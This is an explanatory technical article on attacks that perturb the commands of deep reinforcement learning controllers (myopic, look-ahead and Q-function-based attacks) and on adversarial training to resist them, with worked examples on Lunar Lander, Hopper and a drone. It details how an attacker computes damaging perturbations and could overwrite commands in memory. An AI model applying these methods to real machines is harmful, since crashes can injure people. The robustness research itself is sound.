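# Training Reinforcement Learning Controllers to Withstand Attacks on Their Actions

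## Learned controllers and the ways they can be attacked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Deep reinforcement learning stores the learned behaviour in a neural network. Engineers use it to control drones, walking robots and other machines whose motion is hard to model by hand. The trained network replaces a conventional controller, turning measurements into motor commands many times a second.

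An attacker who changes a network's commands before the machine executes them can make the machine misbehave without altering the network itself. This is called an action attack, or an actuator or actuation attack. The main defence is action-adversarial training, which trains the network against harmful changes to its commands.

### One step of the control loop

*ASGARD* (Salehi and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes the control loop on a small drone. Sensors such as GPS and an inertial measurement unit take readings, and an onboard estimator combines them into a state, mainly position and velocity. The policy, the learned rule that maps states to actions, takes this state and the next waypoint and outputs four numbers: pitch, roll, thrust, and a gain that scales the overall speed. The motors carry out the command, the drone moves, and the sensors take new readings.

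The usual mathematical model of such a loop is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that scores each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Real sensors often reveal only part of the state, so *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) uses the more general partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent receives an observation of the state.

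The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of rewards over an episode with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy from there on. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect if it first takes action a, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows the policy afterwards. The Q-function obeys a recursive relation, the Bellman equation:

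Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the policy picks there. This relation lets a program learn Q from single steps. The program compares its current estimate for (s, a) with the reward it just received plus the discounted estimate for (s′, a′), then reduces the difference. A learned function of this kind is called a critic, and the policy it helps to train is called the actor. An attacker can also use the critic, because it ranks bad commands as well as good ones.

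Policies come in two forms. A deterministic policy gives exactly one command for each state. A Gaussian policy gives the centre and the spread of a bell curve for each command, and the program draws the actual command from that curve.

Three training algorithms recur in work on action attacks. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes commands more probable if they turned out better than expected. PPO clips its objective to remove any benefit from changing a command's probability by more than a set proportion, typically 20 per cent, in one update. *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) introduced deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which learns a critic from a store of past steps and shifts a deterministic policy's output in whatever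 direction raises the critic's estimate. TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018), corrects DDPG's overestimates of value. It trains two critics and uses the lower estimate, updates the policy less often than the critics, and adds a little random noise to the action in the critic's update. The noise gives nearby actions similar values, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

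Ordinary training therefore already includes random noise. DDPG also adds noise to the commands it executes, so that the agent tries actions it would not otherwise try. This noise is not an attack, because it has no harmful aim and DDPG stores the noisy command as the action the agent took, which gives the learner a true record of what the machine did. A standard policy is one trained in this way, with no adversary acting on its commands. A policy's nominal performance is the return it earns when nobody attacks it.

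### The test tasks

Researchers mostly test attacks and defences in simulation. Lunar Lander is the simplest of the common tasks. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a documentation page for a widely used library of test environments, the state holds eight values: the craft's two coordinates, two velocities, angle and angular velocity, and a flag for each leg showing whether it touches the ground. In the continuous version, the policy sends two commands between −1 and 1, one for the main engine and one for the side boosters. A safe landing earns 100 points and a crash loses 100. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3. An episode counts as solved if it scores at least 200.

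The size of a perturbation to these commands is a poor guide to its physical effect, because the engines respond unevenly. The main engine stays off when its command is below zero and runs at 50 to 100 per cent of its power from zero upwards. A change from −0.9 to −0.1 therefore does nothing, while a change from −0.05 to 0.05 takes the engine from off to half power. Similarly, the side boosters do not fire for commands between −0.5 and 0.5.

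The other family of tasks runs on MuJoCo, a physics engine for jointed bodies in contact with the ground. Gymnasium's *MuJoCo* lists eleven tasks, and the walking and running ones appear most often in this literature. The controller's commands are joint torques. In the Hopper task, a one-legged figure must hop forward. Gymnasium's *Hopper* gives it one point for every step it stays upright, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for large torques. The episode ends if the torso drops below a height of 0.7 or tilts by more than 0.2 radians, and otherwise after 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds each. An attacker who topples the figure early therefore removes all the reward it would still have earned, which is far more than it would lose by being slowed down for a few steps.

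| Task | Body | Commands per step | Range of each command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander (continuous) | Spacecraft | 2 | −1 to 1 |
| Hopper | One-legged, in two dimensions | 3 | −1 to 1 |
| HalfCheetah | Runner, in two dimensions | 6 | −1 to 1 |
| Ant | Four-legged, in three dimensions | 8 | −1 to 1 |
| Humanoid | Two-legged, in three dimensions | 17 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

The last column matters for interpreting a budget, the largest perturbation an adversary may apply. A budget of 0.2 on each command is a fifth of the maximum torque for Hopper but half of it for Humanoid.

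### Where a disturbance can enter

A disturbance can reach the loop through the observation, the action, the dynamics or the training reward. An observation attack changes the policy's input without tampering directly with its command; false GPS signals are the standard example. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveys work from 2021 to 2025 and finds that most attacks target the state side of the loop (observations, the environment and the training data), while relatively few target rewards or actions. It puts attacks that alter the network's parameters in a separate category.

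A change in the dynamics, such as a heavier load, a slippery floor, or an adversary pushing on a robot's body, alters how the body responds to a given command. Mathematically, an action attack is a special case of such a change. The policy issues a, but the machine executes a + δ, so the same command from the policy leads to a different next state. If the altered command has to stay within the permitted range, an action attack can do only what the actuators can do, whereas a push to the torso can apply a force that no motor on the robot could produce.

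Reward tampering is an attack on training. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which altered rewards led an agent to learn the policy the attacker wanted. The reward no longer influences the policy's behaviour after training, so *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) treats reward poisoning as a corruption of training data and does not list it among test-time weaknesses.

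The same channel can carry an accident or an attack. Random noise pushes in every direction, and over many steps much of it cancels out. The optional wind in Lunar Lander is a good case, because the simulator computes it from the time and a random starting offset and ignores where the craft is or what it is doing. An attacker can watch the state and push in whichever direction does the most damage at that moment. The difference shows in the mathematics: against noise a designer maximises the average return over all disturbances, and against an attacker the designer solves

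max over π of min over δ of J(π, δ)

where π is the policy, δ ranges over the permitted disturbances, and J is the expected return. A mechanical fault fits neither description well. A dead motor can be a much bigger disturbance than any small perturbation, but nobody aims it or times it, and it often announces itself. Salehi and Pattabiraman point out that hardware safety interlocks exist to catch gross failures of that sort, such as the complete loss of a motor, and do not help against small, gradual changes to commands.

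In a cyber-physical system, where software drives physical machinery, an attacker can alter a command while it is briefly held as data. On the drone that Salehi and Pattabiraman consider, the policy writes its four numbers to memory and the actuators read them from there. Designers can put the network itself in read-only memory, but the commands change at every step and have to sit in writable memory, where malicious software can replace them before the actuators read them. Checks on the policy's inputs don't detect this, because the sensor readings are genuine and the policy's output was correct when it left the network. Attacks can also go undetected when they change faster than the sensors take samples, as in control research cited by Tan, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) in *Robustifying Reinforcement Learning Agents via Action Space Adversarial Training*.

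*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists injury to people nearby among the dangers of manipulating a robot's actions.

### Correction at the next step

*Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2020) argues that action attacks are harder to carry out than observation attacks because the policy still receives the true state. A well-trained policy picks a good command even in a state that an attacker has just pushed it into, so its next command tends to correct for the last perturbation and may cancel it. An attacker who controls the observations avoids this correction and can keep the policy misinformed for as long as the attack lasts.

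For example, suppose a cart on a line has to stay at position 0, and each command moves it by the amount commanded. The policy reads the position and commands the opposite, so from 0.3 it commands −0.3. An attacker then adds 0.2 to every command. If the commands were fixed in advance, the cart would drift by 0.2 per step and be 10 units away after fifty steps. With feedback, it moves to 0.2 and stays there, because each correction undoes the previous push. If the attack stops, the cart returns to 0 on the next step.

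If the attacker instead adds 0.2 to the position reading and leaves the commands alone, the cart settles at −0.2. This is just as far off as under the action attack, but the position reading is now exactly 0. Action-adversarial training has a chance of working because the reading shows the error under an action attack, so a better policy could learn to counter the push and remove the error entirely. Under the observation attack, the policy has nothing in its input to learn from.

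The argument is less certain to hold for a real machine. It assumes a policy that is close to optimal in every state, but training in undisturbed conditions covers few of the states an attacker can produce. Tan and colleagues think these complex nonlinear models tend to diverge badly once they land on an undesirable trajectory. The correction also comes a step late, and the attacker can perturb the correcting command too. A cart on a line can still recover after that delay, but a Hopper episode ends once the torso tilts past 0.2 radians, leaving no next step in which to correct.

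### Adversarial training of image classifiers

The idea of training against an attacker came to control from image recognition. In the early 2010s researchers found that a tiny, carefully chosen change to a picture, too small for a person to notice, could make a neural network misclassify it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the defence its standard form:

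min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, and L the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's answer is. The set S contains the perturbations the adversary may use. The inner maximisation finds the most damaging permitted change to each image, and the outer minimisation adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the changed images.

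A norm, which measures the size of a list of numbers, usually defines the set S. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in the list, the ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. If an attacker shifts the two Lunar Lander commands by 0.8 and 0.6, the perturbation measures 0.8 in the ℓ∞ norm, 1.0 in ℓ2 and 1.4 in ℓ1. A budget of 1 therefore allows this attack under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 but not under ℓ1. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the usual budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 defended models on the public RobustBench leaderboard for the ℓ∞ budget and 20 for the ℓ2 budget.

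Nobody can solve the inner maximisation exactly for a deep network, and the standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at the image or at a random point near it and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, that is, how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. It takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step has left the permitted set, the method moves the point back to the nearest permitted one, and then it repeats:

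xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇L(xₖ)) )

Here α is the step size, and Π projects the result back into the permitted set. The projection clips each pixel for an ℓ∞ budget and shrinks the whole perturbation to the permitted length for an ℓ2 budget. The older fast gradient sign method takes a single step from the original image, as large as the budget allows. Both are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker needs to know the network and its parameters. The trainer then updates the network on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem supports this shortcut, since it implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss.

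PGD could stop at a weak perturbation and miss a much stronger one. To check this, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the end points had very similar losses, with no extreme outliers. They took this as evidence that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Under their strongest attacks, their 2017 networks correctly classified more than 89 per cent of handwritten digits and 46 per cent of CIFAR-10 images.

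*Auto-ART* (2026) recounts how more than fifty defended models were later re-tested with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. In most cases, the original evaluations had overstated robust accuracy by more than ten percentage points. The defences had often worked against the attacks their designers tried but against few others. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest drop in accuracy on clean images, which it calls a common trade-off of adversarial training.

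The scheme can be adapted to control by replacing the classifier with a policy and perturbing the command instead of the image. The minimum and maximum swap places because the agent is trained to maximize reward, whereas the classifier is trained to minimize loss. Control is more complicated because a perturbed command changes every later state, whereas perturbing one image does not affect the next. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how perturbations compound along a trajectory during training, so that an attack that is too strong can make the task unsolvable and leave the agent no signal to learn from, while one that is too weak teaches it little. Attacks also differ in how far ahead they look. The myopic action-space (MAS) attack treats each step on its own, while the look-ahead action-space (LAS) attack spreads one budget over several steps.

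### Robust and resilient control

Control engineers studied attacks long before neural networks were used to fly drones; Lee and colleagues trace work on attack detection and recovery back to 1989. Engineers distinguish between robust and resilient controllers. A robust controller stays stable and performs well under a disturbance of bounded size. An attack may succeed for a time against a resilient controller, but the controller then returns the system to an acceptable, if degraded, state.

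Action-adversarial training aims for robustness, a choice for which Tan and colleagues gave two reasons in 2020. Recovery may come too late when a single failure is catastrophic, and they doubted that a learned policy could be made resilient at all, because such policies behave so badly away from familiar trajectories. The second reason is now less convincing than the first, because Salehi and Pattabiraman's 2026 system places a small second network between the policy and the motors to repair corrupted commands during flight.

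## How harmful action perturbations are computed

An attacker who can alter a controller's commands has to find the most damaging alteration within one control step, and cannot try every possible perturbation. Most attacks therefore follow a gradient, as image attacks do, and how much harm they do depends on which function's gradient they follow.

### What the adversary knows and what limits it

Before picking a perturbation, the best-informed adversary that Schott and colleagues define sees the true state, the policy's observation and the action the policy has just chosen. They add that a designer can easily restrict it to part of this information. Seeing the chosen action matters against a Gaussian policy, which samples its actions at random. An adversary that sees only the state must choose one perturbation that works well on average over all the actions the policy might sample. If it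 also sees the sampled action, it can choose a different perturbation for each one, so it can always do at least as much damage.

Lee, Ghadai and colleagues (2019) presented the best-known gradient attacks on actions in *Spatiotemporally Constrained Action Space Attacks On Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, published at AAAI in 2020. They assume that the attacker can read and alter the stream of commands, run the training simulator forward, and read the policy network's weights, and that the controller has no active defence.

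Other attacks need less access to the controller or the simulator. Wu and colleagues describe LcBT, an attack by Luo and colleagues that doesn't use the network's weights. It divides the range of possible commands into a tree of ever smaller regions and searches the tree for harmful commands, using estimates of return from observed trajectories. An attacker without the simulator can learn a model of the dynamics and plan the attack on that model, as Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) did in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*. On four MuJoCo tasks, their attack degraded performance far more than attacks that used no model.

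The budget limits what the attacker can do with this knowledge. Lee and colleagues interpret it physically in two ways, as the energy needed to influence an actuator and as the size of change that would go unnoticed. Budgets differ widely between papers. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) rescales every command to run from −1 to 1 and allows each to change by up to 0.15 in Ant, 0.2 in Hopper and 0.3 in Lunar Lander. In the main Lunar Lander tests of Lee and colleagues, the largest per-step budget is 1, half of a command's range.

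When the policy and the attacker's budget are fixed, finding the best attack is itself a reinforcement learning problem. In Nie and colleagues' formulation, the states are the same, the actions are the permitted perturbations, the reward is the agent's reward with its sign reversed, and the policy under attack is part of the environment. Some attackers train a second agent on this problem, including those who want to steer the machine to a goal of their own, but training takes many extra samples. Lee and colleagues instead compute each perturbation directly by optimisation, which they consider more practical for attacking a given agent as it runs.

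### The myopic attack

The myopic action-space (MAS) attack solves a separate problem at every step t:

min over δₜ of R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) + R(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T), subject to ‖δₜ‖ ≤ b

Here R is the reward, aₜ is the command the policy chose, δₜ is the perturbation, b is the budget for one step and T is the end of the episode. The sum includes all later rewards, so the attack accounts for the delayed effects of a perturbation. But it chooses each perturbation as if all later commands will be unaltered, even though it will perturb the next one too. In the Hopper task, for instance, a slight lean that the policy could easily correct has little value under this objective, even if a second perturbation would turn the lean into a fall.

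To compute the perturbation, the attack takes the gradient of the estimated return with respect to the command and moves the command downhill:

â = aₜ − η ∇R_adv(sₜ, aₜ)

R_adv is the quantity the attacker wants to minimise, and η is the step size. The raw perturbation is the difference â − aₜ. The attack projects this difference onto the budget, and the machine executes the policy's command plus the projected perturbation. The attacker can also take several gradient steps before projecting. Tan and colleagues, who use MAS for training, repeat the step until the command changes by no more than a small tolerance.

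MAS uses the gradient itself, so a command with a steeper gradient receives a larger share of the perturbation, whereas sign-based image attacks move every pixel by the same amount. The norm determines how much of this imbalance remains.

### Projecting onto the budget

Suppose the budget is 1 and the gradient step produces a raw perturbation of (1.6, 0.4) on Lunar Lander's two commands, where the first number applies to the main engine. Its ℓ2 norm is √(1.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 1.65. An ℓ2 projection keeps the perturbation's direction and divides both numbers by 1.65, which gives about (0.97, 0.24).

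An ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from the size of every entry and sets an entry to zero if the subtraction would make its size negative. The amount subtracted is whatever makes the remaining sizes add up to the budget. In the example it is 0.6, which reduces the first entry to 1.0 and sets the second to zero, giving (1, 0). With two commands, the smaller entry becomes zero whenever the gap between the two raw sizes is at least as large as the budget. A more even perturbation such as (0.9, 0.7) becomes (0.6, 0.4), which still perturbs both commands.

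Because the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation never exceeds its ℓ1 norm, an ℓ2 budget of 1 permits every perturbation that an ℓ1 budget of 1 permits. It also permits others, such as (0.97, 0.24), whose ℓ1 norm is 1.21. The best ℓ2 attack is therefore at least as harmful as the best ℓ1 attack with the same budget. The largest ℓ1 norm that an ℓ2 budget permits grows with the number of actuators. On HalfCheetah, which has six joints, an ℓ2 budget of 1 permits ℓ1 norms of up to 2.45.

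That ordering holds for the best possible attacks but may not hold for those found by a gradient step. For example, if the policy commands 0 on the side boosters, adding 0.24 is too little to fire them, so that part of the ℓ2 attack's budget has no effect. The ℓ1 attack uses its whole budget on the main engine.

### The look-ahead attack

The look-ahead action-space (LAS) attack plans a sequence of perturbations over a horizon of H steps, choosing them to minimise the total reward during and after the attack. Because a single budget B covers the whole sequence, the attacker can save it for steps where a perturbation does more harm.

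The procedure needs a copy of the policy and a copy of the simulator in the machine's current state. At each real step it works as follows:

1. Run the copies forward for H steps. At each virtual step, compute a raw perturbation by gradient descent, exactly as in MAS, and store it.
2. Measure the size of each stored perturbation, which gives a list of H numbers.
3. Project this list onto the total budget B. The result is a separate budget for each step.
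4. Project each raw perturbation onto the budget for its own step.
5. Apply only the first perturbation to the real machine, subtract its size from B, shorten the horizon by one step, and plan again.

When the horizon reaches zero, B and H return to their original values and a new window begins.

The attack thus projects twice, once across steps and once across actuators, and can use a different norm each time. For example, suppose three steps have raw sizes of 2, 1 and 0.5, and the total budget is 1.5. MAS with the same total would have 0.5 for each step. An ℓ1 projection across time gives 1.25, 0.25 and 0, and an ℓ2 projection gives about 1.31, 0.65 and 0.33. The ℓ2 plan adds up to more than 1.5, but the subtraction in the fifth step keeps the perturbations that the machine executes within the total.

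Taken literally, the published algorithm also produces large first perturbations under ℓ2 planning. If all H raw perturbations have the same size, the first receives B/√H, which is √H times the MAS budget of B/H. This is 2.2 times as much for a horizon of 5 and 3.2 times for a horizon of 10. Some of the advantage of LAS over MAS could come from these larger perturbations rather than from planning ahead.

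The published algorithm advances the simulator using the policy's unaltered commands, so the later perturbations in the plan are computed for states that the attacked machine may never reach. Replanning from the true state at every step limits this error. Model predictive control, a standard engineering method, replans for the same reason. Lee and colleagues brought their simulator to the right state by replaying every command since the start of the episode. They acknowledge that this is slow and suggest that a real attacker would have to observe the state directly.

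### Results in simulation

In 2019, Lee and colleagues ran their main tests on a PPO policy in Lunar Lander, with total budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and horizons of 5 and 10 steps. For MAS, they divided the total budget equally across the steps, which gave between 0.3 and 1.0 per step. As a baseline, they added a random perturbation within the same per-step budget. They ran each attack for ten episodes.

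LAS did more damage than MAS in every combination. With B = 3 and H = 5, it was the only attack that clearly reduced the lander's return. At B = 5 over the same horizon, MAS had a visible effect too, and LAS reduced the return severely. Spreading the same total over ten steps weakened the attacks in most cases. Ten episodes is a small sample, but the ordering recurred on other tasks:

| Task | Policy trained with | Total budgets B | Effect of the attacks |
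|---|---|---|---|
| Bipedal Walker | PPO | 7, 8, 9 | LAS generally stronger; MAS sometimes effective too |
| Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker | DDQN | 3, 4, 5 | LAS stronger; both attacks did more harm than to PPO policies |
| Hopper | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | LAS generally stronger; MAS left some episodes unharmed |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | LAS generally stronger; MAS cut returns sharply even at B = 2 |
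| Walker2d | PPO | 2, 3, 4 | LAS generally stronger; effects small at B = 2 |

Bipedal Walker and Walker2d are two-legged walkers. DDQN (double deep Q-network) is a training method that learns a Q-function and picks the command with the highest value.

MAS can match LAS at larger budgets. On several tasks with a horizon of 5, LAS lost its advantage once the total budget exceeded a certain level. Lee and colleagues suggest that, by then, a larger budget could no longer make LAS more harmful.

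The norm used across time also affected how much harm the attack did. An ℓ1 projection produced a few strong perturbations with pauses between them, while an ℓ2 projection produced an almost continuous attack, which did more harm. On Lunar Lander, the concentrated perturbations tended to shut off the main engine, but the policy often had time to fire it again before the craft hit the ground. A continuous attack leaves less opportunity to recover in this way.

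Return is an imperfect measure of the damage. Under attack, the PPO lander in one episode touched down, took off again and hovered until time ran out, losing points for fuel. The DDQN lander crashed immediately, which ended the episode before it could lose many more points. An operator would probably prefer the hovering lander, but hovering can lose more points than crashing.

LAS also spread its perturbations unevenly over the actuators. Against the PPO lander, with B = 4 and H = 5, the main engine received most of the perturbation in all but one of the episodes shown, and in one of them LAS stopped perturbing the side boosters after about 270 steps. The main engine also received most of the perturbation on the DDQN lander, as did the left hip on Bipedal Walker. Lee and colleagues propose using the attack to find the actuators that most need protection.

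### What the attack on a PPO policy actually descends

The method so far requires the gradient of R_adv, which the attacker doesn't have. The attacker doesn't know the true reward function, and differentiating the return would also require differentiating the machine's dynamics. Lee and colleagues therefore use a surrogate function taken from the trained agent. For DDQN, the surrogate is the learned Q-function. For PPO, it is the probability density that the policy assigns to each command, on the assumption that a well-trained policy gives high probability to commands that earn high reward. The attack on PPO therefore moves towards commands that are unlikely under the policy.

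What this means for a Gaussian policy can be worked out directly. The derivation is an inference from the published algorithm and not a finding of the paper. For one command with mean μ and spread σ, the density p(a) and its gradient are

p(a) = C · exp( −(a − μ)² / 2σ² )

∇p(a) = −p(a) · (a − μ) / σ²

where C is a constant. A descent step therefore gives

a − η∇p(a) = a + η · p(a) · (a − μ) / σ²

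The added term has the same sign as a − μ, so the attack pushes the sampled command further from the policy's mean in the direction it already deviated. The expression does not include the reward.

Suppose the lander's policy has a mean of 0.2 and a spread of 0.1 for the main engine, and the attacker's budget is 0.6. If the policy samples 0.25, the attack raises it to 0.85, and the engine runs at about 92 per cent power. If it samples 0.15, the attack lowers it to −0.45, and the engine shuts off. When the craft is falling too fast, more thrust may even help it, while losing the engine could destroy it. The two samples are equally likely, so the attack is equally likely to raise or lower the thrust command. If the controller always executes the mean, as deployed controllers often do, the gradient is exactly zero and the attack has no effect.

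The density does give some information about how much harm a perturbation would do. For a typical sampled action, halving the spread of one command doubles the push on it relative to the others. Training may narrow the spread where errors do more harm, which would concentrate the attack on the actuators and moments where precision matters. This could explain why LAS beats MAS on PPO policies even though it doesn't use any information about which direction is harmful. It also makes the PPO results weaker evidence of which actuators are vulnerable, since the attack may have focused on the main engine because the policy was most certain about that command.

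Lee and colleagues defend their surrogate with a convergence argument. They treat its gradient as the true gradient plus noise and apply a 2015 theorem by Ge and colleagues, which shows that noisy projected gradient descent comes close to a local minimum with high probability. The theorem requires a smooth, bounded objective and bounded noise that averages zero, has the same variance in every direction, and is independent from one step to the next. Lee and colleagues admit that independence is hard to verify and that it is hard to say whether the assumptions hold for a given agent.

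The noise assumption looks wrong in principle for a Gaussian policy. The density at a given command is fixed, so the surrogate's gradient there has the same error every time the attack computes it, and taking more steps will not average out this bias. Descent on the density may well converge, but to the least likely command within the budget, which is not necessarily harmful.

The comparison with random noise is also inconclusive. Random perturbations usually use only part of the budget, while MAS tends to use all of it when the step size is large. MAS could therefore do more harm than random noise just because its perturbations are larger.

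The DDQN surrogate is better, though it has a related flaw. To let DDQN handle continuous commands, Lee and colleagues used a form of Q-function from Gu, Lillicrap and colleagues (2016), in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration*:

Q(s, a) = V(s) − ½ (a − μ)ᵀ P (a − μ)

Here μ is the best command in state s, and P is a matrix that sets how quickly value falls as the command moves away from μ. The network learns P from rewards, so P reflects which commands matter most in each state. But the function is symmetric about μ, so it gives the same value to 0.6 too much thrust and 0.6 too little, even if only one of them causes a crash. The finding that the main engine attracts most of the attack is therefore better supported for the DDQN lander than for the PPO one. DDQN's better surrogate may also help explain why the attacks hurt its policies more. Lee and colleagues attribute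 the difference to PPO's random draws, which they think made its policy more tolerant of disturbances.

### Attacking through a learned Q-function

A Q-function without the symmetric form can give the two directions different values. MAS is meant to minimise the return after one perturbed command followed by normal behaviour, which is Q(s, a + δ) apart from discounting. The Min-Q attack of Nie and colleagues minimises Q(s, a + δ) directly. It uses the same projected gradient descent as the image attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget ε, but lowers the Q-value instead of raising the loss. Their training code takes 15 to 20 equal steps, just enough to reach the edge of the budget if the gradient keeps its sign.

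Their 2025 tests include a control that the 2019 experiments lacked, in which each command is perturbed by the full size ε with a random sign. Descent on a Gaussian density produces almost exactly this perturbation under an ℓ∞ budget, if the step is large enough and the draws for different commands are independent. The table gives average returns for standard policies, with ε = 0.15 for Ant and 0.2 for the other tasks.

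| Task | Trained with | No attack | Random size and sign | Full size, random sign | Min-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | 1,876 | 540 |
| Hopper | PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 2,713 | 1,551 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 3,992 | 2,511 |
| Ant | TD3 | 5,548 | 5,447 | 4,656 | 3,435 |
| Hopper | TD3 | 3,155 | 2,145 | 2,134 | 1,110 |
| Walker2d | TD3 | 3,953 | 3,925 | 3,581 | 1,938 |
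| HalfCheetah | TD3 | 9,745 | 8,985 | 7,661 | 5,984 |

Full-size pushes did more harm than random ones in every row, though the difference was negligible on Hopper with TD3. Choosing the direction with a Q-function, as Min-Q does, added much more harm. Min-Q removed roughly two to five times as much return as a push of the same size with a random sign. On Walker2d with PPO, the random-sign attack reduced the policy's return by 8 per cent and Min-Q reduced it by 42 per cent.

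The damage also rose steeply with the budget. Against the TD3 policy on Walker2d, Min-Q removed about 10 per cent of the return at ε = 0.1, half at 0.2 and 88 per cent at 0.4. Random perturbations at 0.4 removed only 12 per cent, so a policy that tolerates large random perturbations can still be vulnerable to smaller deliberate ones.

The attacker first needs the Q-function. PPO's own critic usually estimates only the value of a state and can't compare commands, so Nie and colleagues trained a separate Q-function for each policy they attacked. In principle, this training requires records of states, commands and rewards, but not the policy's weights. The records must include commands the policy would rarely issue, because the attack has to compare them. Where the Q-function is wrong, the attack pushes the command in a poor direction, and a tester may wrongly conclude that the policy is robust.

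Min-Q is also as myopic as MAS, because its Q-function estimates the value of an action as if no further perturbations will follow. When Nie and colleagues replaced this Q-function with a worst-case critic, which estimates value as if every later step will also be attacked, the PPO policies' score on Walker2d fell from 2,511 to 1,319.

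## Training a policy against a gradient-based action attack

At the 2020 American Control Conference, Tan and colleagues, including three of the researchers behind the MAS attack, presented a defence based on it. They attacked a policy at every step of its training so that it would learn to land a spacecraft while its commands were being altered.

### The objective and the training loop

They state the goal as a max-min problem:

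max over θ of E[ min over δₜ in B of R(sₜ, aₜ + δₜ) ]

Here θ is the policy's parameters, B is the set of perturbations within the budget, and R is the cumulative reward of an episode. The formula is the image-classification objective with minimum and maximum exchanged. Tan and colleagues point out that a policy's parameters affect the reward only through the commands it issues, whereas a classifier's parameters appear directly in its loss. The outer problem therefore needs a reinforcement learning method, and they chose PPO. For the inner problem they used MAS, which here descends the policy's own probability density in place of the unknown reward function.

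Training repeats these steps:

1. The policy network reads the state and outputs a Gaussian distribution, and the program draws a command aₜ from it.
2. The program moves the command down the slope of the density, with a step size of 3.
3. It repeats this until the command changes by less than a set tolerance.
4. It subtracts aₜ from the result and projects the difference onto the budget, which gives δₜ.
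5. The simulator executes aₜ + δₜ and returns a reward and the next state.
6. After enough steps, PPO updates the policy. Later perturbations come from the updated policy.

Image attacks usually take a fixed number of gradient steps. Tan and colleagues instead continued until the command settled, to make sure that the result "actually corresponds to bad action". On a Gaussian density, however, the command quickly settles far from the mean, whether or not it is harmful there. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the sampled command lies one standard deviation above the mean, the slope of the density is about 24, so a single step of size 3 moves the command by more than 70 units. The density there is practically zero, so the loop stops. The projection then shrinks the perturbation to the largest size the budget allows.

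The printed pseudocode would not run as intended. It compares a signed difference with the tolerance, so for a single command the loop can end before taking a step, and it never carries the new command to the next iteration. The working program presumably has neither error.

### Which action the update credits

PPO raises the probability of actions that turned out well. Under attack, it could do this for either the command the policy sampled or the one the machine executed. Tan and colleagues do not state which they use. They write only that they add the perturbations and then train with standard policy gradient methods, and their pseudocode gives the update in one line.

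The choice between crediting the drawn command and crediting the executed command can determine whether the policy learns to resist the attack at all. In the earlier example, a cart has to stay at position 0 while an attacker adds 0.2 to every command. A learner that credits the drawn command finds that drawing −0.2 at position 0 keeps the cart in place. It learns to subtract an extra 0.2 everywhere, and the error disappears. A learner that credits the executed command finds that executing 0 keeps the cart in place, so it tries to issue 0. The attack adds 0.2, and the cart ends up as far off as before training.

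Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, proved results of this kind for simpler algorithms that store values in a table. Q-learning, which updates each value towards that of the best action available next, converges to the policy that would be best if nobody altered its actions. They also gave the executed actions to a version of Sarsa, an algorithm that updates each value towards that of the next action taken. When it converges, its policy accounts for alterations at later steps but ignores the one at the current step. In one of their grid-world tests, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning headed for the bottle and this version of Sarsa avoided it. They note that Q-learning would avoid it too if the program recorded each action before the alteration.

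They did not test PPO. If PPO assigned credit to the executed commands, it would probably resemble that version of Sarsa, because its measured returns would include the harm from later attacks but the current perturbation would count as the policy's own choice. It could learn to avoid states where attacks are dangerous, but not to counter the current perturbation.

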